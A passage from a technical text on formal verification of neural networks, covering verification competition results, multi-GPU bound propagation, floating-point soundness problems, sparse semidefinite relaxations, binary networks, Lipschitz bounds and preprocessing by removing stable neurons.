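| VGG16 | 138 million | one pixel to 150,528 values | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The largest image generator has about 5,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both solved every problem in both benchmarks. Both kinds of network have five inputs, so the verifier has to cover only a small five-dimensional box, however many neurons the network has, and it can split that box along its inputs. In the generator, one input sets the distance to a vehicle ahead and the other four control the surroundings. The first part of the network draws the scene, and the second part estimates the distance from the picture. The specification requires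 this estimate to stay close to the requested distance.

VGG16 classifies photographs of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Some of its 18 verification problems allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow every value to change. The first layer has 64 neurons at each pixel position, about 3.2 million in all, and each neuron takes input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. Changing one pixel can affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of these neurons, and the rest stay constant. A proof for VGG16 can therefore cover changes to just one pixel. The tool nnenum solved 15 of the 18 problems without a graphics card.

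The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG16. A transformer multiplies computed values together and applies softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so a verifier needs relaxations for these operations as well as for ReLUs. The benchmark's networks are simplified to two or three layers, with an easier version of one normalisation step. The specification lets each of the 3,072 colour values change by up to 1/255, a single brightness step. NeuralSAT proved 67 of the 200 problems and PyRAT proved 83.

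Even a tiny network can be hard to verify if the specification covers a large input set. The cersyve networks have at most six inputs, but their specifications cover a controller's whole state space instead of a small neighbourhood. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, NeuralSAT solved 10 and PyRAT solved 8.

### Which problems enter a benchmark

The share of problems a tool solves also depends on how the benchmark's designers chose them. For the vision transformers, they removed images on which a strong attack found a counterexample and images that a simple linear-bound method could already prove. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the attack succeeds on 200 and the simple method proves 600. A tool that proves 125 of the remaining 200 scores 62.5 percent on the benchmark, although it and the simple method together prove 72.5 percent of all the images. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks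 also leave out easy proofs, but they keep some images with known counterexamples. The VGG16 designers describe no such filter, so the 100 percent on VGG16 is not directly comparable with the 62.5 percent on the transformers.

Training also affects how easily a network can be verified. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with linear bounds, which tends to make later proofs easier. One of the two transformers was trained with a small penalty on loose interval bounds. The CORA benchmark deliberately includes both networks trained in the ordinary way and networks trained with two methods designed to help verification.

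A problem also counts as solved when a tool finds a counterexample. On the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN solved 43 of 45 problems, all by finding counterexamples. On the CORA benchmark, 131 of its 153 solutions were counterexamples. An aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million inputs, the most in the competition, was fully solved, but all six answers were counterexamples. Finding a forbidden output in a network that large is useful, but it doesn't show that a tool could prove such a network safe.

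### Using several graphics cards

Some networks are too large for the memory of one GPU. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques used to train large models for use in the library behind α,β-CROWN, and tested them on two GPUs with 48 GB of memory each.

Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds, so each card does part of every multiplication. For a layer of 262,144 neurons, peak memory fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per card. Keeping the bounds equally tight in deeper networks would require the cards to exchange data at every step, so the implementation uses interval arithmetic for hidden neurons inside a group of split layers. For a network labelled 256×2, the bounds matched the single-card result to within 10⁻⁷. The lower bound was off by up to 5.6 for the 256×4 network and by up to 792 for the 256×6 network. All of these bounds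 were sound, but those for the 256×6 network would be too loose to be useful for most proofs.

The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the weights. Each card stores a slice of every weight matrix, and the cards assemble a full matrix just before using it. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent on networks with wide layers.

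This saving has a limit because every card still holds complete coefficient matrices. Take d layers of width h, P cards, and C coefficient matrices in memory at once. A simple estimate of peak memory, counted in stored numbers, is

(d + C)h² on one card, and (d/P + 1 + C)h² on each of P cards.

For d = 4 and C = 2, using two cards reduces the peak per card from 6h² to 5h², and adding more cards cannot reduce it below 3h². The measured savings were larger than this formula predicts. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference partly to single-card overheads that the formula omits.

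During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes for each neuron use the most memory, and this technique does not split them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof on the larger CIFAR-100 network, but neither technique reduces the number of cases. Even 1,024 cards working on different cases at full efficiency would add only ten levels to a full search tree.

The sharded version's 27-fold advantage over a single card in early runs was misleading because the two had processed different workloads. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found the error and added a setting that makes both process the same number of cases per round, so their peak memory can be compared directly.

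### How a claimed proof can be wrong

A proof that assumes exact real arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, partly because rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 is 1, but (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ is 0 because 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸. Different machines and libraries can add a neuron's inputs in different orders. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but satisfied it on another.

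*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single activation function, SoftSign, which computes x/(1 + |x|). In real arithmetic the function never decreases. In 32-bit arithmetic its value is 0.9375 at 15 but falls to about 0.93749994 at about 15.00000286. This happens because the computer rounds the denominator up from about 16.00000286 to about 16.00000381, which makes the fraction too small. A proof in real arithmetic that SoftSign never decreases therefore does not hold for the program that runs.

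A violation of this size matters only if the output is very close to the limit, but competition results show that such cases occur. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 of 200 problems as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported 29 as violated. These add up to 219, so at least 19 problems received both answers. The strict ranking gave both tools full credit, while the ranking with tolerance penalised NNV for 19 answers. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its unusually high count.

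Ordinary programming errors are harder to detect. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof looks the same as a true one. Removing images with known counterexamples, as the transformer benchmark does, also removes problems that could expose a faulty verifier.

SoundnessBench, designed by the α,β-CROWN team, addresses this with 50 problems whose answers are known. Each has a counterexample that the designers hid from standard attacks, so any claimed proof is wrong. The benchmark's network has 1.7 million parameters. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but claimed 12 proofs, and CORA found none and claimed 18. The strict ranking still awarded points for these false proofs, presumably because the counterexamples narrowly missed the limit when the organisers reran them. With the tolerance, NeuralSAT's score on this benchmark fell from 420 to −1,500, and CORA's from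 180 to −2,700.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, consists of networks built from 100 logic formulas with known answers, much as in the hardness proofs. Half of the specifications hold. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly, but the formulas are small, with at most 100 variables.

### Proofs about the program that runs

General software verifiers can analyse a network's actual C code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 problems with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11 percent of the problems correctly and 3 percent incorrectly, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

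Verification is difficult partly because code may call mathematical functions such as tanh, whose rounding differs between libraries. Supplying the verifiers with explicit code for these functions hardly helped. The tools have improved since 2018, though not steadily. The largest network tested has 170,000 parameters, about 800 times fewer than VGG16, and the tools cannot yet handle networks of that size reliably.

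### Comparison with a language model

In October 2026, Mistral AI reported that its language model Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. That is about 7,600 times as many as VGG16 has and 14 million times as many as the larger vision transformer has. In 32-bit format, the weights alone would take up 4.2 terabytes, enough to fill 88 cards of the type that Vorobyov and Ilyushin used. Splitting the weights across cards would solve only the storage problem. The transformer results suggest that looseness and the number of cases would become obstacles long before a network reached that size.

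safeNLP was the benchmark in the 2025 competition most closely related to language models. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies it. Each specification covers a box that contains the vectors of several rephrasings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of these specifications and found counterexamples to the other 647. The proofs cover the classifier but not the language model that produces the vectors, and a new rephrasing can fall outside the box.

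### A checklist for claims about large networks

1. Find the exact input set. Note how many inputs may vary and by how much, since one changed pixel and a changed image can appear under the same parameter count.
2. Check which part of the system the proof covers. Any component that prepares the input, such as a language model or a camera, may lie outside it.
3. Count proofs, counterexamples and undecided problems separately, and note the time limit and hardware.
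4. Find out how the authors chose the problems. Removing easy proofs lowers the solved share, and removing known counterexamples hides false proofs.
5. Look up the training method and the accuracy on ordinary inputs. A network can be easy to verify and still be a poor classifier.
6. Check whether the guarantee is certain or only probable, and whether the tool is sound.
7. Find out whether the proof covers real arithmetic or the rounded arithmetic of a particular program and machine. If it covers only real arithmetic, look for a margin larger than the possible rounding error.
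8. Look for independent confirmation. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Without one, agreement between two unrelated verifiers and a clean result on problems with known answers are useful evidence.

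## Using layer-to-layer sparsity in semidefinite relaxations

Most of the bounds discussed so far are linear, meaning they place each ReLU between straight lines. A semidefinite relaxation uses quadratic constraints instead, which also limit how neurons can vary together. It can be much tighter than a linear relaxation, but the computation it requires grows so steeply with the number of neurons that it soon becomes impractical. Since each layer of a network depends directly only on the one before, a verifier can often split this computation into smaller pieces without loosening the bound.

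### Writing ReLU with quadratic constraints

A neuron with input z has the output y = ReLU(z) exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. In 2018, Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang used this description to build a semidefinite relaxation for certifying robustness.

The relaxation gives every product its own variable. For the hand-checked network, f = h₁ + h₂ with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), let v be the list (1, x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂) and M = vvᵀ the 5 × 5 matrix of all products of two entries. The quadratic equation for h₁ then becomes a linear equation in the entries of M, with the h₁·h₁ entry equal to the sum of the h₁·x₁ and h₁·x₂ entries. A matrix of the form vvᵀ is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalue, or equivalently wᵀMw ≥ 0 for every vector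 w. It also has rank one, because all its columns are multiples of v. The relaxation drops only the rank condition, which leaves a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem in which a matrix variable must be positive semidefinite.

On the square from −1 to 1, this SDP gives f ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.414. The true maximum is 2 and the triangle program gives 3, so the SDP proves the specification f ≤ 2.5 without splitting any cases. With z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, the whole proof is one identity:

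1 + √2 − f = (1 − x₁) + [(1 − x₁²) + (1 − x₂²)]/(2√2)

+ [(2h₁ − z₁ − √2)² + (2h₂ − z₂ − √2)²]/(4√2)

− [h₁(h₁ − z₁) + h₂(h₂ − z₂)]/√2

The last bracket is zero because of the ReLU equations, and every other term is non-negative on the square. An SDP solver finds the coefficients of such a proof.

The improvement comes from the relation z₁² + z₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 4, which the triangle relaxations omit because they use only each neuron's separate range.

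A semidefinite bound can be looser than the triangle bound. Suppose a single neuron's input z lies between −1 and 3, written as (z + 1)(z − 3) ≤ 0. At z = 0, the SDP allows outputs up to √3/2, or about 0.87, while the triangle allows only 0.75. Adding the triangle's upper edge to the SDP as a constraint rules out the larger outputs.

### Why the dense version is expensive

The matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, plus one for the constant 1. Most SDP solvers use interior-point methods, which improve a solution step by step from inside the allowed set. For a matrix of size n and m linear equations, Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, give the time for each step as

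n³m + n²m² + m³,

up to a constant factor. Memory grows with n² + m². They report that most general-purpose solvers could not handle n above a few hundred, with m above a few thousand, on a regular computer. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons already has n = 1,785.

### Splitting a matrix along its zeros

Many entries of this large matrix are unnecessary, because no constraint multiplies neurons in distant layers. To see how a solver can use this, take the matrix with rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2), an example from Zheng and colleagues. For a vector (a, b, c), the matrix gives the expression

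2a² + 2ab + b² + 2bc + 2c² = (2a² + 2ab + b²/2) + (b²/2 + 2bc + 2c²).

The brackets equal 2(a + b/2)² and 2(b/2 + c)², so neither can be negative and the full matrix is positive semidefinite. Each bracket corresponds to a 2 × 2 matrix, each containing half of the full matrix's middle entry. If that entry were 0.9 instead of 1, no split would work, because each small matrix needs a share of at least 0.5 to be positive semidefinite. The full matrix would then have a negative eigenvalue.

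Whether such a split is always possible can be read from a graph with one node per row of the matrix and an edge between nodes i and j wherever the off-diagonal entry (i, j) may be non-zero. In the example, this graph is the chain 1–2–3. A clique is a set of nodes that are all connected to each other, and it is maximal if no larger clique contains it. The chain's maximal cliques are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has a chord, which is an edge between two nodes that are not neighbours in the cycle.

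A matrix with a chordal graph is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, one for each maximal clique. This decomposition theorem, which dates from the 1980s, lets a solver replace one large condition with several small ones without loosening the relaxation.

The theorem fails for graphs that are not chordal. One counterexample is the 4 × 4 matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal, the entries 1, 1, 1 and −1 around the cycle 1–2–3–4–1, and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 ± √2, all positive. A split would need four 2 × 2 matrices, one for each edge, each with diagonal entries that add up to at least 2. Together they would add up to at least 8, but the diagonal of the original matrix adds up to 6. The remedy is to add an edge by treating one of the zeros as an entry that could be non-zero. With an edge between nodes 2 and 4, the cliques are {1, 2, 4}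 and {2, 3, 4}, and the theorem applies.

The theorem also has a dual for matrices with missing entries, such as the products of distant neurons in M. If the known entries form a chordal pattern and the block for every maximal clique is positive semidefinite, the missing entries can be chosen to make the whole matrix positive semidefinite, so the solver never has to compute them.

### A chain of adjacent layers

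The ReLU equation for a neuron multiplies its output only by itself, the constant 1 and outputs of the previous layer. In the graph that connects variables multiplied together, two neurons in one layer and two in the next form a cycle of four without a chord, so we make the graph chordal by also connecting all neurons within a layer. The maximal cliques are then pairs of adjacent layers, each with the constant 1 added. Neighbouring cliques overlap in one layer, so the cliques form a chain.

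Suppose a network has 50 inputs and 19 hidden layers of 50 neurons, which makes 20 layers of 50 variables. The undivided matrix has size 20 × 50 + 1 = 1,001. The decomposition replaces it with 19 blocks of size 50 + 50 + 1 = 101. If the work grows with the cube of the matrix size, it falls by a factor of roughly 50, from about 10⁹ to 19 × 101³ ≈ 2 × 10⁷.

This estimate leaves out the work of keeping the blocks consistent. Each pair of neighbouring blocks shares 51 rows and therefore 51 × 52/2 = 1,326 distinct entries, so the 18 overlaps add 23,868 linking equations. If a solver treated these as one dense system, the term m³ would be about 1.4 × 10¹³. The same formula gives about 1.1 × 10¹³ for the undivided problem, with three constraints per neuron, so dividing it would save nothing. A solver therefore has to use the fact that each equation involves only a few blocks.

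The saving also depends strongly on the network's shape. The networks in the table all have 1,000 variables and differ only in how these are arranged into layers, with the input again counted as a layer.

| Layers × width | Blocks | Block size | Sum of cubes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 10 | 99 | 21 | 9 × 10⁵ | about 1,100 times |
| 20 × 50 | 19 | 101 | 2 × 10⁷ | 51 times |
| 4 × 250 | 3 | 501 | 4 × 10⁸ | 2.7 times |
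| 2 × 500 | 1 | 1,001 | 10⁹ | none |

For K layers of width w, decomposition reduces the work by a factor of about K²/8, to about 8Kw³. The work then grows linearly with depth instead of cubically, but doubling the width still multiplies it by eight. An image classifier with 784 inputs and a first hidden layer of 500 neurons has a block of size 1,285, regardless of its other layers.

### Chordal-DeepSDP

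DeepSDP, a verifier by Mahyar Fazlyab, Manfred Morari and George Pappas, searches for multipliers that combine all the quadratic constraints into a proof like the identity above. It also accepts specifications that relate the output to the input, for example that a network simulating a machine moves the machine's state by at most a distance r, |f(x) − x| ≤ r. Such a specification contains products of inputs and neurons in the last hidden layer. These products connect the two ends of the chain of layers to form a ring, which is not chordal.

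In *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022) restore chordality by adding the last hidden layer to every clique. They prove that the result, Chordal-DeepSDP, is equivalent to the undivided problem, so it verifies exactly the same specifications. The equivalence requires every activation constraint to stay within two adjacent layers. DeepSDP can also use constraints that compare the slopes of any two neurons, but these would fill in the zeros, and the example network's 950 hidden neurons form more than 450,000 pairs.

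In the example with 20 layers of 50 variables, Chordal-DeepSDP has 18 blocks of size 151, and the estimated saving falls from 51 times to 16 times. A refined version, Chordal-DeepSDP-2, splits every block except the first into two, of sizes 101 and 51, which raises the estimated saving to 43 times. Any proof Chordal-DeepSDP-2 finds is valid. Xue and colleagues conjecture that it never misses a proof that Chordal-DeepSDP would find, and they saw no loss of accuracy in their tests.

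Those tests used networks trained to predict how a cart with a pole on top moves in 0.05 seconds. Joining t copies of the network end to end predicts t steps ahead and produces a very deep, narrow network. With four hidden layers of 40 neurons per copy, three steps give 484 variables. At this size, DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on a server with 692 gigabytes. On a smaller version with 10 neurons per layer, both decomposed methods were much faster than DeepSDP.

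Xue and colleagues then used a standard program to rewrite DeepSDP's problem in its dual form before solving it. This often made DeepSDP more than ten times faster, possibly because the dual form suits the solver's internal rules. In tests of up to 30 steps, or 4,800 neurons, the faster DeepSDP beat Chordal-DeepSDP almost everywhere and Chordal-DeepSDP-2 on the shallower networks. Chordal-DeepSDP-2 still scaled best with depth. Decomposition therefore helps on deep networks, but less than the first comparison suggests, and the way a problem is passed to the solver can matter as much as its mathematical structure.

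### Going beyond products of two variables

All these relaxations use products of at most two variables. They are the first level of the moment-SOS (sum-of-squares) hierarchy, which Jean-Bernard Lasserre introduced in 2001. At level r, the matrix has a row for every product of up to r variables. The proofs have the same form as the identity for the hand-checked network, except that the constraints may be multiplied by sums of squares of polynomials instead of constants. Higher levels never give worse bounds, and under mild conditions on a bounded input set, the bounds converge to the true optimum.

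The size of the matrix limits how far a verifier can go. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Magron and Wang, 2022) explains that, with n variables at level r, this size is the number of ways to choose r items from n + r. For 1,000 variables, it is 1,001 at level 1 and 501,501 at level 2. Splitting the network into cliques of 100 variables reduces the level-2 size to 5,151 per clique, which is still far too large for most solvers. A clique of two adjacent layers with eight neurons each has a level-2 size of only 153.

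Splitting by cliques of variables uses correlative sparsity, meaning that most pairs of variables never appear together. For example, minimising x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ subject to x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 and x₂² + x₃² ≤ 1 never links x₁ with x₃. At level 2, two matrices of size 6, one for {x₁, x₂} and one for {x₂, x₃}, replace a single matrix of size 10. Adding the constraint (1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)² = 0 would remove this sparsity, because its expansion contains x₁x₃.

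Term sparsity means that most products are absent, even if the variables appear together. The polynomial 1 + x₁⁴ + x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴ has a term containing both variables, so correlative sparsity does not help. But a proof that it is positive needs rows only for 1, x₁² and x₂², not for all six products of degree up to two. The two kinds of sparsity can be combined. Leaving out products is always sound, but it can loosen the bound if the best proof needs one of them.

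At level 1, splitting by chordal cliques does not weaken the bound. At higher levels, the sparse bounds still converge if the cliques have the running intersection property, which means that we can order them so that each clique's overlap with all earlier ones lies inside a single earlier clique. A chain of layers has this property. Convergence can still be slower than in the dense version, and *A Characterization for Tightness of the Sparse Moment-SOS Hierarchy* (Nie, Qu and colleagues, 2024) points to examples where the dense hierarchy reaches the exact answer at some level and the sparse one never does. The paper shows that, when a sparse level's best bound is attained, the level is exact if and only if the proof splits into pieces that each use the variables and constraints of only one clique. In a layered network, a proof that needs the product of a neuron in layer 1 and one in layer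 5 does not split this way.

*Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) applies both kinds of sparsity to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. Its method lets the user choose the degree of the multipliers. With constant multipliers, it matched DeepSDP's accuracy and scaled better with depth. With second-degree multipliers, its bounds were close to exact on a ReLU network with eight layers of eight neurons, but it took longer than DeepSDP. On 100-layer networks, the version that ignores sparsity passed the 1,000-second limit after only two neurons per layer.

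All of these networks had random weights, so the results are hard to generalize to trained networks. In a ten-layer sigmoid network with 50 neurons per layer, for instance, the output converged to a single point. Tight bounds on an almost constant function are little evidence that the bounds would be tight for a trained network, whose outputs have to differ between inputs.

### Binary networks

A binary neural network replaces ReLU with the sign function, so every hidden neuron outputs −1 or 1. The weights are −1, 0 or 1, which saves memory on small devices. For a neuron with input z and output y, the quadratic constraints are y² = 1 and yz ≥ 0.

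The plain first-level SDP based on this description is weak. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović et al., 2024) proves that for every binary network with at least two hidden layers, some linear objective gets a worse bound from the SDP than from ordinary linear programming. The paper fixes this by adding constraints that are redundant in the original problem. For instance, if a neuron has s non-zero weights, the weighted sum of its inputs is at most s, so (y + 1)(s − weighted sum) ≥ 0 always holds. This inequality does not follow from the other constraints once the rank condition is dropped. With such constraints added, the SDP bound is never worse than the linear one.

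Their cliques are smaller than pairs of layers. For two hidden layers, connecting the neurons within the first one is enough, so each clique consists of that layer plus either one input or one neuron from the second layer. The size of the largest block then doesn't depend on the number of inputs. With 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons, the largest block has size 502 instead of 1,285, but there are 1,284 blocks of that size.

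Yang and colleagues tested two networks of this size on 100 images of handwritten digits, using a 12-core desktop computer. In network A, 34 percent of the weights are zero, compared with 19 percent in network B. The exact method solves a mixed-integer program, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. The distance is how much each pixel may change, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| Network, distance | Proved robust, linear program | Proved robust, SDP | Proved robust, exact | Average time, SDP | Average time, exact |
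|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 3.6 s | 0.04 s |
| A, 0.5 | 31 | 60 | 94 | 6.7 s | 1.2 s |
| A, 1 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 10.8 s | 252 s |
| A, 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 38 s | 428 s |
| B, 0.25 | 14 | 59 | 95 | 12 s | 2.2 s |
| B, 0.5 | 0 | 23 | 63 | 42 s | 221 s |
| B, 0.75 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 139 s | 456 s |

The SDP proved far more images than the linear program, but the exact method proved the most in every row. Yang and colleagues report that the SDP was 4.5 times faster than the exact method on average, but the exact method spent much of its time on images that the SDP could not prove. On the images that the SDP did prove, the exact method was faster in five of the seven rows. For network A at distance 1, it took 1.4 seconds on those images and the SDP took 8.2.

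The SDP did better when the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel. A Euclidean ball is a single quadratic constraint, which an SDP can include directly but which makes the mixed-integer program nonlinear and harder to solve. At a length of about 10 on the same brightness scale, the SDP proved 36 images robust for network A in 20 seconds on average, while the exact method proved 30 and took 447 seconds. For small changes, the exact method again proved more.

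Rounding is a particular problem for binary networks, because the sign function jumps at zero. If a solver computes a neuron's input as −1.95 × 10⁻¹⁴, the true value could just as well be positive. Yang and colleagues therefore gave the exact method a margin of 10⁻⁷ around zero. An SDP solver's output is also approximate, but it is easier to correct. Suppose the computed proof matrix has a smallest eigenvalue of −10⁻⁶ instead of 0. With 1,000 variables between −1 and 1, the squared length of the vector v is at most 1,001, so weakening the bound by about 0.001 makes it valid again.

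### Lipschitz constants for a given network

The same tools can bound a network's Lipschitz constant. Where a ReLU network is smooth, its slope depends only on which neurons are active. Let uⱼ be 1 if neuron j is active and 0 if not. In the hand-checked network, f changes by u₁ + u₂ per unit of x₁ and by u₁ − u₂ per unit of x₂. If every input may change by up to the same amount, the Lipschitz constant is the maximum of

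t₁(u₁ + u₂) + t₂(u₁ − u₂),

where t₁ and t₂ lie between −1 and 1. The exact value is 2. Replacing u = 0 or 1 by the equation u(u − 1) = 0 gives a quadratic problem, and its first-level SDP has the optimum 1 + √2, by the same calculation as before. This is much better than the layer-by-layer estimate of 4. With this constant, one evaluation at the centre of the square is enough to prove f ≤ 2.5, which took sixteen with the estimate of 4.

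Magron and Wang describe a sparse version of this method for larger networks. It also includes the condition (u − 1/2)z ≥ 0, which links each u to its neuron's input z. The equations z = Ax + b, where A contains the first layer's weights, connect every input with every neuron, which destroys the sparsity. The method therefore keeps one dense first-level matrix for these equations and adds many small level-2 matrices, each for only two variables. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, it uses one matrix of size 2,569 and 1,284 matrices of size 6.

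They compare it with LiPopt, a 2020 method by Fabian Latorre and colleagues that uses linear programs and benefits from sparse weights. Each lower bound in the table is the steepest slope among 50,000 random points, so the true constant lies between that and the computed upper bound.

| Network | Lower bound | Sparse SDP | LiPopt, degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 80 inputs and 80 neurons, narrow band of weights | 1.05 | 1.45 in 3 s | 1.55 in 2 s |
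| Random, same size, widest band tested | 1.86 | 2.68 in 10 s | 4.68 in 71 s |
| Trained digit classifier, 784 inputs and 500 neurons | 9.69 | 14.56 in 12,246 s | out of memory |

On the trained network, the plain first-level SDP gave 17.85 in 2,869 seconds, so the tighter bound took about four times as long. In the first row, LiPopt at degree 4 gave a slightly tighter bound (1.43) than the sparse SDP, but it took 128 seconds, and it ran out of memory on the wider bands.

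Computing one constant takes more than three hours, but a verifier can reuse it for many images. Magron and Wang report a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score difference for each of the 45 pairs of digits, valid over a region that contains all possible images. The bounds range from 7.36 to 10.23. Proving robustness for a new image then requires only one run of the network. If the highest score exceeds another class's score by 0.8 and the bound for that pair is 8, the other score cannot become higher within a distance of 0.1 from the image. However, a bound for the whole region has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere in it, so a verifier that examines only the neighbourhood of one image can often prove more.

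LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, estimates Lipschitz constants from a different quadratic constraint. When the input of a ReLU changes by Δz, its output changes by Δy, in the same direction and by no more than Δz, so Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0. This holds for any two inputs, so the constraint can be used without knowing which neurons are active. These constraints also connect only adjacent layers. Xue and colleagues based much of their analysis of DeepSDP on an earlier chordal decomposition of LipSDP. Estimating the Lipschitz constant is unnecessary for networks designed to have a small one.

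### Do these methods compete with bound propagation?

None of the experiments in this section includes α,β-CROWN or a similar tool, so they give no direct comparison, but the network sizes suggest that semidefinite methods are far behind on large networks. The trained digit classifier above has about 400,000 parameters, and one Lipschitz bound for it took hours, while in 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 17 specifications on a network with 138 million parameters. Those proofs covered much smaller input sets, but bound propagation also has the advantage of consisting mainly of matrix multiplications, which run well on graphics cards. Yang and colleagues describe solvers that combine bound propagation with gradient steps as the state of the art on several benchmarks, and note that their own method inherits the limits of interior-point solvers.

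Some faster SDP solvers split the problem into simple steps and handle larger matrices, but Newton and Papachristodoulou note that one of them, CDCS, often gives less accurate solutions. In 2020, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues developed a method that works on the dual problem, uses steps that need less computation, and can verify networks with many inputs.

Semidefinite relaxations look most useful where linear bounds are weakest. One such case is a deep, narrow network, such as a small controller or simulator applied many times in a row. Another is a quadratic specification, such as a limit on Euclidean distance or on how much a system amplifies its input. Yang and colleagues also suggest replacing the linear relaxation in branch and bound with their SDP. The binary-network results show both the promise and the difficulty of this idea. A tighter bound can remove many branches, but an SDP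 that takes 10 seconds saves time only if it replaces more than about a thousand linear programs that take 0.01 seconds each.

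## Reducing or training the network before verifying it

The methods so far take the network as it is. We can also simplify the network first, or train it so that it takes less work to verify. Descriptions of both approaches often use the word "sparsity", which can mean three different things:

- Many weights are zero, so most possible connections are absent.
- Many neurons are always off, meaning that they output zero for every allowed input.
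- Many neurons have a fixed state, either always off or always on, so a verifier never has to split on them.

The maximum number of cases for a verifier depends only on how many neurons are unstable, meaning that they have no fixed state, and deleting weights need not reduce that number. In the hand-checked network, setting one weight of each hidden neuron to zero gives h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₂). This removes half of the hidden layer's weights, but both neurons are still unstable on the square from −1 to 1. Keeping all the weights and adding a bias of 2 to each original neuron makes both always active, because x₁ + x₂ + 2 and x₁ − x₂ + 2 are never negative on that square.

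Deleting a weight can make a stable neuron unstable. If x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 2 and 3, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is always active. Without its connection to x₂, the neuron's input is x₁, which can have either sign.

Deleting weights, usually called pruning, often helps anyway because it tends to narrow the neurons' ranges. Suppose a neuron has 100 weights of 0.1, each of its inputs can vary by ±0.1, and its pre-activation is 0.6 at the centre of the input set. Its range is 0.6 ± 1, so it is unstable. If pruning removes half of the weights and leaves the centre at 0.6, the range shrinks to 0.6 ± 0.5 and the neuron becomes stable.

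### Removing stable neurons exactly

We can delete a neuron that is always off, since it contributes nothing, and absorb one that is always on into the next layer's weights, since it is a linear function of its inputs. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) turns these two rules into a preprocessing step for existing verifiers. The layer below, adapted from the paper's example, has inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and feeds two outputs, y₁ and y₂.

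| Neuron | Range of its input | State | Weight in y₁ | Weight in y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) | −5 to −1 | always off | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 3) | 1 to 5 | always on | −1 | 1 |
| a₃ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + 3) | 0 to 6 | always on | 1 | 1 |
| a₄ = ReLU(1 − x₂) | 0 to 2 | always on | 1 | 1 |
| a₅ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | −2 to 2 | unstable | −1 | 1 |

Dropping a₁ and replacing a₂, a₃ and a₄ with their inputs gives

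y₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 − a₅

y₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 + a₅.

The outputs now depend directly on x₁ and x₂ as well as on a₅, and many verifiers do not accept connections that skip a layer. Zhong and colleagues therefore put the linear parts back into the layer as new neurons that are always on. For y₂ this is m₂ = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ + 7), whose input is at least 3. For y₁ the linear part x₁ − x₂ + 1 can fall to −1, so they add 1 before the ReLU and subtract it afterwards:

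m₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2), y₁ = m₁ − 1 − a₅, y₂ = m₂ + a₅.

The layer has shrunk from five neurons to three, and both outputs are unchanged on the whole square.

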